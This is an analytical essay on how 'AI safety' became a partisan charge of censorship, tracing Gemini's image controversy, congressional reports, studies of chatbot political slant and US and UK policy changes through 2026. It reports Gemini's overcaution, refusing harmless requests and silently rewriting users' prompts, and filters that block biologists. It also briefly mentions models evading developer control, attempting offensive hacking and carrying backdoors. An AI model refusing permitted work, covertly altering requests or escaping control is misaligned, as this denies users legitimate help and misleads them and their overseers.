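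*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives Google's account of what failed. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense, which produced the diverse soldiers. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive, which led to the refusals to draw white people.

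Adding a random ethnicity to requests for pictures of people can be useful, but it can also produce absurd pictures. Suppose that the app does this to 60 percent of all such requests, and that 50 of every 1,000 concern a particular historical group. About 30 of those 50 pictures could then come out wrong. If the app first used its language model to identify requests that implied a certain kind of person, and left those unchanged, far fewer would be at risk. With a model that recognized 95 percent of the historical requests, only one or two pictures could come out wrong. Mowshowitz proposed a check much like this and guessed that he and one engineer could build it in a day.

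He therefore doubted that the result was wholly an accident, since adding diversity to every request would predictably produce diverse Vikings. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, thought that nobody at Google had set out to draw a female pope, and that the company had botched an attempt to reduce bias while hurrying to catch up with its rivals. Dave Willner, who had recently run trust and safety at OpenAI, similarly told Platformer that the problem was solvable but that Google's staff probably hadn't had the time or resources to solve it. An organization can be both careless and one-sided, and it is more likely to overlook a mistake that fits its staff's preferences.

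Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, rejected the idea that her field was to blame. She argued in TIME that ethics work starts by listing how people will foreseeably use a product, and that historical pictures are an obvious use. Google had tried to avoid pictures that show only white people but had ignored this use.

A failed fairness adjustment counted against safety as a whole partly because of how Gemini worded its refusals. A user who asked for a picture of a white family and got a lecture on harmful content saw the language of content safety, whatever Google's engineers called the feature. Other refusals strengthened the connection. Gemini refused to draw the Tiananmen Square massacre because images of real violence can be upsetting, which Reason, a libertarian magazine, called "a patronizing kind of 'safety.'" The app also changed users'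 requests without telling them, so the pictures looked like proof of a hidden agenda. Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction, thought the secrecy was itself a safety problem because Google was training a system to deceive its users.

House Republicans linked the pictures to the Biden administration by sharing a newspaper cover about them with the caption "Joe Biden's America", although nobody had shown that the government was involved.

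*Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater*, a 2022 post on a forum of the effective altruism movement, where many members worry about extinction, warned that companies were calling content filters "AI safety" to protect themselves from liability. It predicted that people who disliked the filters would then dismiss the whole field, and suggested that companies should admit when they were blocking something for fear of a lawsuit. Its evidence was thin, mainly a handful of tweets. One commenter replied that a few filters would hardly affect the much older quarrel between safety and ethics researchers. Another pointed out that the left also resented filters, for example when they blocked sex education.

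### What officials did to social networks

*Jawboning* is informal government pressure on private companies to restrict speech that the government itself couldn't lawfully ban. The Biden administration often did this during the pandemic, and the best evidence comes from the companies' own records.

The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) states that by the end of 2021 Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their policies in direct response to the administration's criticism. This is the Republican majority's account, but internal emails support important parts of it. In March 2021 a White House adviser complained to Amazon about misinformation, and about a week later Amazon stopped promoting some anti-vaccine books. In July a Facebook executive asked why the company had removed claims that Covid-19 was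 man-made. A colleague answered that the company had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more" and shouldn't have removed them.

In August 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta for months to censor some posts about Covid-19, including humor and satire. He called the pressure wrong and said he regretted not speaking out against it, but he also wrote that Meta itself had decided to remove the posts. The White House replied that it had encouraged responsible actions to protect "public health and safety". Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Jordan in September 2025 that officials had also pressed it about videos that didn't break its rules.

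Two months before Zuckerberg's letter, the Supreme Court had thrown out the main lawsuit over this pressure. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users asked for an order to stop officials from pressuring the platforms. The Court ruled six to three that they had no standing, meaning they hadn't shown the kind of injury that would let them sue. Each needed to connect a particular official's pressure to a platform's treatment of their own posts, and to show that the same thing would probably happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often started before officials contacted them. Facebook, for example, had restricted the plaintiff with the strongest case before nearly all of its contacts with the White House and the health agencies.

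The majority also found errors in the lower courts' account of the facts. A trial judge had written that Twitter set up a special process for the government's "censorship requests". The record showed that an official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had told him about a portal for reporting such problems.

The Court in *Murthy* didn't decide whether the government's pressure had violated the First Amendment, although people sometimes cite the case as proof that the government did nothing wrong. A month earlier, the Court had unanimously confirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing speech on the government's behalf. That case concerned a New York official accused of pressuring insurers to drop the National Rifle Association.

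Both parties share the worry, since any administration can pressure a company. The R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government* describes a heated House hearing in February 2024 at which Republicans and Democrats imagined very different abuses of the same power.

### The House report on AI

In December 2024, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee applied this history to AI. Their staff report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, argues that the Biden administration was trying to control AI to suppress speech. It quotes at length from *Written Testimony of Greg Lukianoff* (2024). Lukianoff, who runs the free-speech group FIRE, had told the February hearing that the worst threat from government was overregulation that would make AI less useful for adding to human knowledge.

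The report's case rests on a timeline of public events, from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights through the voluntary commitments to Biden's executive order. The timeline includes a May 2023 White House meeting with the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the new US AI Safety Institute test their models before release.

The report interprets the voluntary parts as coercion. A company that receives a "voluntary" request from the White House knows that the same government can regulate it, investigate it or stop buying its products. The emails about Facebook show that this worry is more than theoretical. The executive order was also partly mandatory, since it used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report their test results.

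But courts require something closer to a threat before they treat a government's request as coercion. If every request from a powerful government counted, no company could ever make a voluntary promise to one. The companies also had their own reasons to sign the White House commitments, such as good publicity and the hope of milder laws. Musk's xAI never signed them and kept releasing new versions of Grok, which shows that refusal was possible, though it doesn't prove that the other companies felt free to refuse.

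The report's concern about testing before release is that an office that sees every important model first would be well placed to object to its opinions. A document from the Senate Commerce Committee offers a precedent. Congress created the cybersecurity agency CISA with bipartisan support to protect national security, and the document argues that it became "an unaccountable censorship agency". CISA did forward complaints about false election posts to social networks in 2020, although it had stopped by the 2022 elections. Whether or not that was censorship, an agency founded to protect computer systems had become involved in what people wrote online. The best reason to worry about an AI testing office is that its role could expand in the same way, even if no one had bad intentions at the start.

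The charge of censorship also extends to government funding. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Representative Harriet Hageman, who sat on the subcommittee that investigated these matters, recalls an earlier report on National Science Foundation grants that gave university and nonprofit teams millions of dollars for AI tools to find misinformation. She calls these "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools" and has promoted a Preventing AI Censorship Act. The grants were real, but the tools were for sorting posts that people had written, so they are relevant to the moderation of social networks and have little to do with how anyone controls a chatbot.

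The documents and interviews behind *Censorship's Next Frontier* show that officials met the companies and wanted models to produce less biased and "harmful" output. The officials had said so themselves in the executive order and the commitments. Their requests may have changed what some chatbots say about politics. The evidence for Facebook includes an employee's explanation that the company removed posts under pressure, but no comparable message about a chatbot's political answers seems to have become public. In March 2025, three months after the report came out, the committee asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration about AI.

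### Do chatbots lean left?

Early studies gave language models political questionnaires. In 2024 David Rozado gave 24 chatbots 11 such tests, and most scored left of center. Critics often object that nobody uses a chatbot this way. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed the same year that models often give different answers when they can reply freely instead of choosing from a list.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall avoided this problem in 2025 by asking readers. They had 24 models from eight companies answer 30 political questions, on subjects such as gun control and transgender rights. More than 10,000 Americans each judged about 18 times whether an answer was slanted and in which direction. They rated nearly all the models as leaning left, and rated one widely used model that way on 24 of the 30 questions. Democrats often saw the slant too, though Republicans saw more of it. OpenAI's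 models had the strongest perceived slant, followed by those of Musk's xAI. Google's had the weakest, a year after the Gemini pictures.

The method measures what readers perceive, so an accurate answer would count as slanted if the facts favored one party. But partisan sensitivity can't easily explain the agreement between Democrats and Republicans. Westwood and colleagues also found that simply telling a model to be neutral made readers see less slant and made Republicans somewhat more interested in using it.

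Another method is to give a model two mirror-image requests, as researchers do with résumés that differ only in the name. Mowshowitz made this kind of comparison when he complained that Gemini would argue against having children but was reluctant to argue for having them. The method can detect bias that a total count of refusals would miss. Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 such pairs and refuse 40 requests. One refuses 20 from each side, which is annoying but even-handed, while the other refuses five from the left and 35 from the right, which is plainly one-sided.

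AI companies now run tests like this themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic published results for 1,350 pairs of requests, which tested whether a model answered both requests in a pair with similar depth and willingness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, GPT-5 in 89 and Meta's Llama 4 in 66. One of Anthropic's own models did the grading, so the results call for caution, although Claude did not come first. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed political bias. Most questions to ChatGPT aren't political, so this figure reveals little about how often its political answers are biased. At a billion answers a day, that rate could still mean up to 100,000 biased answers daily.

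At least some of the lean comes from the training that models get after their first round. Rozado tested five models that had not had this further training, and they scored near the center, though their answers were often incoherent. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that training on human ratings moved models toward the opinions of liberal and well-educated Americans. But that training teaches a model to be helpful and clear as well as to refuse, so these results don't show that safety rules caused the shift. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained models only to prefer true statements over false ones, and the models also came to prefer left-leaning political statements. If that holds in general, training for maximum truth-seeking won't produce the politics that Musk expects.

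A newspaper can have a slant without suppressing anything, so a slant alone isn't censorship. A slant is more worrying if everyone depends on a single source, as Andreessen predicts. The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (2024) describes a more relaxed view, that there is no "single Truth Engine" and people would abandon a search engine that behaved like Gemini. Google's quick retreat supports this view, but the similar slant of models from so many companies is evidence against it, because a user who leaves one may find much the same politics in another.

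### From one meaning to another

Nearly all of this evidence concerns content safety and fairness work. The officials who called Facebook asked it to moderate posts. Gemini's pictures came from an attempt to avoid stereotypes, and the slant studies measure answers about politics. A conclusion about AI safety in general would require a further premise connecting this evidence to tests for hacking or bioweapons.

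Replacing "safety" with more exact names shows the gap in the argument. Its premises become that officials used content safety to suppress lawful opinions, and that a test of whether a model can break into a computer is catastrophic-risk safety. These premises don't show that the test suppresses opinions.

The tests have little to do with opinions. In December 2024, the same month as the House report, the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's model o1 that covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The hacking part used 40 public challenges, which typically require the model to retrieve a code hidden in a computer system. o1 solved 45 percent of them, and the best comparison model solved 35 percent. Writing poems for Biden but not for Trump would not affect a model's score. The American institute also had no authority to stop a release.

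Some tests do examine what a model says, because a model can give weapons instructions in text. When the institutes tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they also examined whether users could get around its refusals. A strict defender of free speech might object to these refusals too, since much of the information is legal to publish. That position is consistent, and it doesn't depend on anything that happened to Facebook or on any political slant. It also differs greatly from the complaint about "woke AI", because a filter that stops questions about proteins blocks biologists whatever their politics.

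Critics can try to link testing for weapons risks to censorship by pointing to institutions. The people who did that testing worked in bodies that also had instructions to study bias, and Biden's executive order included "discriminatory outputs" in the definition of red-teaming. In May 2024 the administration's advisory committee called AI safety "expansive". A critic who concluded from these documents that safety included controlling speech had read them correctly. The founders of the institutes had chosen the broad mandate, which gave critics their best quotations.

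But a mandate to study bias doesn't show that the weapons tests were a cover for that work or would have turned into it. CISA's history makes such a change a reasonable fear, and the usual protection is to write down what an office may not do. The House report recommends a similar limit, that the federal government stay out of private companies' decisions about "misinformation" and "bias" in their algorithms and training data. If Congress adopted that rule in full, the testers could still check whether a model can hack a computer or help someone make a pathogen.

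## How the argument became government policy

The Republican Party adopted the censorship charge before the House report on AI appeared. Its July 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order, which it said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing." Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025 and revoked the order that day. Over the next year, American and British officials cut speech and fairness work from their AI safety programs but kept most of the testing for hacking and weapons, and later expanded it.

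### Everything at once

The repeal did not distinguish among the four meanings of "AI safety." Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* had given grounds for the charge, since its opening lists fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation before risks to national security. But it also required developers of the largest models to report their red-team results, including tests of whether the models could help with biological weapons. Trump revoked the whole order in a document that canceled nearly 80 Biden-era orders and memoranda, which ended the reporting requirement along with the order's civil rights principle.

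Three days later he signed a replacement, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". This left room for some safety work because the new policy also named national security as a goal, and a model that helps foreign hackers threatens national security. A White House fact sheet quoted in Government Technology uses a phrase about free speech and human flourishing taken from the party platform.

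The replacement also required the budget office to revise its rules for how agencies use AI themselves. The old rules separated "safety-impacting" from "rights-impacting" systems, which roughly matches the distinction between product safety and fairness work. The new rules, issued in April 2025, merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI. An agency that uses software to decide who gets health coverage must still test it first, keep a person in charge and offer an appeal. The rules no longer explicitly require the agency to look for disparities between groups and reduce them.

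Trump's officials also complained that Biden's order held back the AI industry. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order from December 2025, calls Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". This complaint is separate from the one about speech, since a company can object to paperwork about pathogens without believing that the paperwork censors anyone. Officials often made both complaints together, which makes it hard to tell which one led them to end a given program.

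### Paris and London

Vice President JD Vance took the argument abroad on February 11, 2025, at a summit in Paris that followed the one at Bletchley Park. The hosts had already replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title, and Reuters reported that the American delegation would include nobody from the US AI Safety Institute. In The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, Vance told the other leaders that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety but about "AI opportunity", and that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety".

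Vance's examples were narrower than that. He recalled AI pictures of a Black George Washington, an obvious reference to Gemini. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against online moderation, quotes his promise that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". He supported protecting a child from an online predator, but not keeping an adult from an opinion that a government considers misinformation. He also promised to block foreign adversaries who use AI to strengthen their armies and spy services (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He rejected the word "safety", most content moderation and European-style regulation, but not child protection or national security. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a favorable review, praised the speech for rejecting "speech-limiting" regulation,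 though Vance gave no reason to think that testing AI for hacking limits speech.

On February 14 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI *Security* Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change", while his department said that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". These statements are not quite consistent, because the institute's founding paper had included biased answers and discrimination in one of its four areas of testing, though it had never announced a program on freedom of speech. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start. His account matches where most of the effort went better than it matches what the government had promised in 2023.

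The institute kept chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images on its list, so it retained the part of content safety that deals with crime. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programs in his department would handle bias. One of these was a competition for tools to reduce it. He also kept loss of control as a concern, without using that term. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

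Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's remarks closely resembled Vance's. The timing and the phrase about freedom of speech suggest that British ministers wanted to please Washington. Britain had also joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. But Kyle told Parliament that the name matched what the public expected of such a body, and no published document shows that American officials asked for the change.

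Fairness researchers disliked the change whatever the motive. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. The AI Now Institute, an American group critical of large AI companies, objected to the partnership with Britain's defense scientists and argued that security flaws in frontier models make them a threat in military use. The British institute still did some work on the social effects of AI. Its researchers later published an experiment with nearly 77,000 people on how well chatbots change political opinions.

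### New instructions and a new name

In March 2025, before the American institute was renamed, *Wired* reported that NIST, the institute's parent agency, had sent new instructions to the outside organizations in its research consortium. They no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted from members. The earlier version had encouraged work on finding and fixing discrimination by race, sex, age or wealth. The new one gave priority to "reducing ideological bias" and dropped work on tools for labeling AI-made content and tracing its origin.

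This was the clearest attack on the phrase "AI safety" itself. The phrase had been one of 20 items on the consortium's original list, separate from fairness, so NIST could easily have removed only the fairness items, but it removed both. It also kept the idea of bias but changed its meaning from how a model treats people to the opinions a model expresses, which it called "ideological bias".

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) includes the censorship charge that "censorship and regulations" had been used for too long "under the guise of national security". Lutnick added that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

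Lutnick's statement then gives the center much of the institute's old national security work. CAISI would make voluntary testing agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick gave no example of the old institute censoring anyone under the guise of national security, though the tests that CAISI inherited would be the natural place to look for one. The institute had also never legally limited anyone, because it had no power to stop a release.

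Apart from the name, there were two real changes. The mandate dropped bias and individual rights, and it made foreign models a main target, with CAISI looking for hidden "backdoors" and "malign foreign influence" in them. It mentions covert, malicious behavior only in adversaries' systems, and doesn't mention that an American model might evade its developer's control. The word "demonstrable" may explain the omission, because in June 2025 loss of control was still mostly a prediction. After the break-in at Hugging Face a year later, that was no longer a reason to exclude it.

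### The Action Plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), summarizes the plan as a call to remove onerous regulations, but the plan also gave agencies specific instructions. On speech and fairness, it told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. On product safety, it told the Federal Trade Commission to review earlier investigations for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

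The plan supported catastrophic-risk safety much more than Vance's speech had. CAISI was to test frontier models for national security risks, and laboratories with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The plan also proposed research on how models work internally and how to keep them under control. It justified this research partly on the grounds that military commanders can't rely on a system they don't understand. Researchers who worry about extinction have wanted the same studies for years.

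On the same day, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The table shows how the main acts of 2025 affected each kind of work. "Not addressed" means a document contains neither a cut to the work nor a commitment to continue it.

| | Product safety | Content safety | Fairness work | Catastrophic-risk safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeal of Order 14110** | Consumer principle ended | Plans for content labels ended | Civil rights principle ended | Reports on red-teaming ended |
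| **UK renaming** | Not addressed | Speech dropped, fraud and child abuse images kept | Dropped | Kept |
| **NIST instructions** | Not addressed | Content labels dropped | Replaced by "ideological bias" | The words "AI safety" dropped |
| **Creation of CAISI** | Not addressed | Foreign influence added | Not addressed | Weapons and hacking kept, loss of control not addressed |
| **AI Action Plan** | Past FTC cases under review | Misinformation dropped, checks on Chinese censorship added | Diversity dropped | Expanded |
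| **"Woke AI" order** | Not addressed | New conditions on federal models | Diversity treated as a bias | Not addressed |

### Rules for what a federal chatbot may say

The "woke AI" order sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's evidence was again the Gemini affair.

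The administration had accused its predecessor of controlling what AI says, but it began by setting conditions of its own. That summer, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, wrote to the leading developers urging them to resist. He argued that the order gave them a financial reason to avoid any answer that might upset the president. Other critics pointed to the order's definitions. Its examples of dogma include critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism, and none come from the right. In experiments that varied the names on job applications, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often. A model that reports this finding is giving a factual answer about something the order describes as ideology.

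The two principles can also conflict. The study by Suyash Fulay and colleagues suggested that training a model only to prefer true statements may move it to the political left. A developer who then adjusts the model until readers from both parties consider it neutral could make it somewhat less accurate.

Defenders reply that the order governs only what the government buys. It says the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and a company that dislikes the terms can still sell to other customers. A public agency also has good reason to want a neutral chatbot. The Supreme Court gives the government wide freedom in choosing what to pay for, but it ruled in 2013 that Congress couldn't require groups that accepted money to fight AIDS to adopt the government's position on prostitution as their own. By that reasoning, the government can probably lawfully set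 conditions on the version of a model it buys, but probably not on the company's other products.

A rule for federal purchases can change what private users read, although no official has asked for that, because a company may sell the same model to everybody. Suppose a company earns $200 million a year from federal customers and $9.8 billion from others, and a separate federal version would cost $50 million a year. If changing the model's political answers for everyone would lose the company less than about half a percent of its other business, doing so is cheaper than making a separate version. If a separate version costs only $1 million a year, the company has little reason to change the public one.

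The lower figure may be more accurate. Westwood and colleagues found that instructing a model to be neutral was enough to reduce the slant that readers perceived, and a developer can add such an instruction for one customer without retraining the model. Guidance from the budget office in December 2025 also made the order milder than its title suggests. It mostly requires disclosure, which people who complain about secret rules have always wanted. Agencies have to obtain documents from vendors, such as a usage policy and a description of the model, along with a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The guidance doesn't set a minimum score for neutrality.

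A dispute with Anthropic gave a better reason to distrust the defense. In February 2026 the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon labeled it a risk to the defense supply chain, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might sabotage. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March as probable retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related one. Trump had applied "woke" to a company's refusal to allow uses the government wanted, since neither of Anthropic's limits concerned diversity or the politics of a chatbot's answers.

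### From social networks to AI laws

In autumn 2025 Senator Ted Cruz's staff turned the charge into an argument against new AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship* is mainly about the cybersecurity agency CISA and social networks, but its last part covers NIST and the National Science Foundation. It cites NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI as evidence against the agency, pointing to the entries on hateful content, bias and disinformation. Red-teaming used to mean looking for flaws that hackers could exploit, and Cruz's staff also object that the Biden administration stretched the term to cover looking for discriminatory outputs.

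They are right about the definition, but their case is weaker where they describe ARIA, a NIST testing program, as part of a "censorship apparatus" that forced companies to honor their voluntary pledges. ARIA's pilot was open to volunteers and tested whether chatbots would reveal the plots of television shows, plan meals for people with particular diets and provide reliable travel information. The television task was a proxy for the general problem of keeping protected information secret. A later round could have covered politics, but the pilot is poor evidence that anyone had begun to censor AI.

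The section on the science foundation relies even more on prediction. Cruz's staff count more than 100 grants for research on misinformation between 2021 and 2023, worth over $66 million, and predict that the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, will support similar research. Their example is a Berkeley project on how well language models can measure things like income inequality and the representation of race in stories. Such a project produces measurements and doesn't restrict what any model may write. The staff themselves write that the Biden administration "stopped short" of its AI agenda at the Department of Homeland Security, and that a regime for censoring AI "may have been only a matter of time".

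Their most important recommendation is that Congress should not consider new federal AI regulation until it has passed limits that keep CAISI and the research resource from curtailing speech. The limits are reasonable, and CAISI could accept them without giving up any of its hacking tests. Making them a precondition is less reasonable, because a bill about pathogens would then have to wait until Congress had settled a dispute about social media.

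Trump's December 2025 order used a related argument against the states. It singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force models to "produce false results". The argument has some merit against a law that demands equal selection rates. In the hiring filter example, demographic parity would have meant passing at least a dozen unqualified people. But Colorado's law required only reasonable care and didn't set a quota. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and proposed a national law that would override them, with an exception for child safety. Child safety was again the only protection against what chatbots say that Republicans were willing to keep.

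### Testing before release returns

House Republicans had treated the institute's access to unreleased models as a warning sign in December 2024, but by 2026 a Republican administration wanted more of that access. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. xAI had never signed Biden's voluntary commitments.

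On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It still praises the removal of the previous administration's constraints, but adds that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations". The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group skeptical of AI regulation, attributes the change to Claude Mythos's hacking ability. The order asks companies to give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and rules out any mandatory license. The officials who review the models include the director of CISA, the agency that Cruz's committee had accused of becoming the "Thought Police" about eight months earlier.

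Critics soon called the program voluntary in name only, because a company that refused could expect the treatment Anthropic had received from the Pentagon. House Republicans had made a similar complaint about Biden's commitments. The critics also objected to the classified tests and the lack of any way for a company to appeal. An office that works in secret with no written criteria could easily begin to object to a model's opinions, though so far nobody seems to have shown that this one has.

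Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that barred foreigners from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities fast enough, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the ban on June 30. The stated purpose of the controls was security, and they led to the entire public losing access to a chatbot, which no earlier American action in the name of AI safety had done.

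### Censorship in Chinese models

The Action Plan had given CAISI one task that involved assessing models' political answers. CAISI was to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". In autumn 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate party narratives about four times as often as American models. Such testing is a form of content safety, although the administration presented it as national security.

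On August 13, 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained to Lutnick that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings about manipulated content. His letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), cites press reports for this claim. He asked whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda and disinformation. He also asked why the White House had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's head in April, and why his successor, Chris Fall, had left in July after three months.

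Khanna had no inside evidence about the reason for the silence, and the words "as appropriate" allow CAISI to publish nothing. But if the press reports are right, his letter shows that CAISI kept publishing about hacking after it had stopped publishing about speech, even when that speech was Chinese propaganda. In July, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The letter also reversed the parties' usual positions, with a Democrat demanding that a Republican administration expose censorship.

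### The charge against the evaluators

Private evaluators drew criticism once politicians and journalists began to propose placing them inside AI companies. The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, argues in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (September 21, 2026) that these evaluators resemble the "trust and safety" experts of the social media years. It says that developers commission evaluations, evaluators publicize alarming incidents, donors pay for journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power.

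Its best example of a direct link is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Trump's account without banning him, such as delaying his posts by seven days. Two years later OpenAI put him on a committee for a program on public participation in AI rules. The program included questions about how a chatbot should discuss public figures. His involvement in both connects social network moderation with chatbot moderation, as Andreessen had predicted, but has no bearing on whether a model can break into a computer.

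The case against METR, which does study such dangers, rests on its chief executive's support for open borders and its collaboration with RAND, a research organization that gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither fact shows that METR has tried to change a model's answers about immigration or anything else. The foundation's stronger point concerns independence, because some investors in AI laboratories also fund the groups that assess them. An evaluator with such ties might be too lenient with a developer, which is a different problem from censorship. METR doesn't look especially lenient in its published reviews of Anthropic, where it complains about inadequate evidence.

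The foundation also warns that whoever defines "safe" AI will influence what models say and who can use them. The limits on Claude Fable 5 are an example of the second concern, because they restricted who could use the model. The filter blocked biologists regardless of their politics, so it is better criticized as over-refusal than as censorship of opinion. A strict defender of free inquiry can still fairly object that a company was restricting access to scientific knowledge.

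### September 29

Eight days after the foundation's attack, Trump and the heads of the leading companies endorsed outside evaluation. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised internal controls to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, staff with enough authority to use those controls, and a board-level committee to review progress. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that "independent auditors" will assess whether systems work as their designers intended, and that the companies will try to keep models from hacking "in unintended ways".

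The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". He said the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Like Biden's commitments of July 2023, the accord is voluntary, came from a White House meeting and relies on outside testers. The reported terms don't mention bias, discrimination or trust and safety teams, which all appeared in Biden's version. The remaining terms are close to the subject of *Concrete Problems*, which is systems that do something their designers didn't intend.

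Trump also issued an executive order that day telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. He thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had polled his followers on social media, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes were for "super" over "superior". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

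The order redefines a term used in research on catastrophic risk, but it neither cuts nor protects any of the four kinds of work. Bostrom used "superintelligence" in 1998 for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and researchers on catastrophic risk still use it that way. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order gives the term the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Under that definition, the elevator camera and a spam filter both count as Super Intelligence in federal documents.

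Agencies have mostly complied, though the old term still appears. Half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "superintelligence" for models that come near the word's original meaning. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. He meant the hypothetical kind, but under the definition that federal agencies now have to use, his ban would cover every AI system in the country.

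## What the confusion did to public debate

Researchers were arguing about which dangers deserved attention well before politicians turned against AI safety. In 2023 fairness researchers argued that people worried about extinction were distracting the public from existing harms, and political scientists have since tested that claim in experiments. Pollsters have often asked voters about safety rules, but they seem not to have asked what voters think "AI safety" means. That makes it hard to measure how much confusion over the term contributed to the backlash.

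### The pause letter

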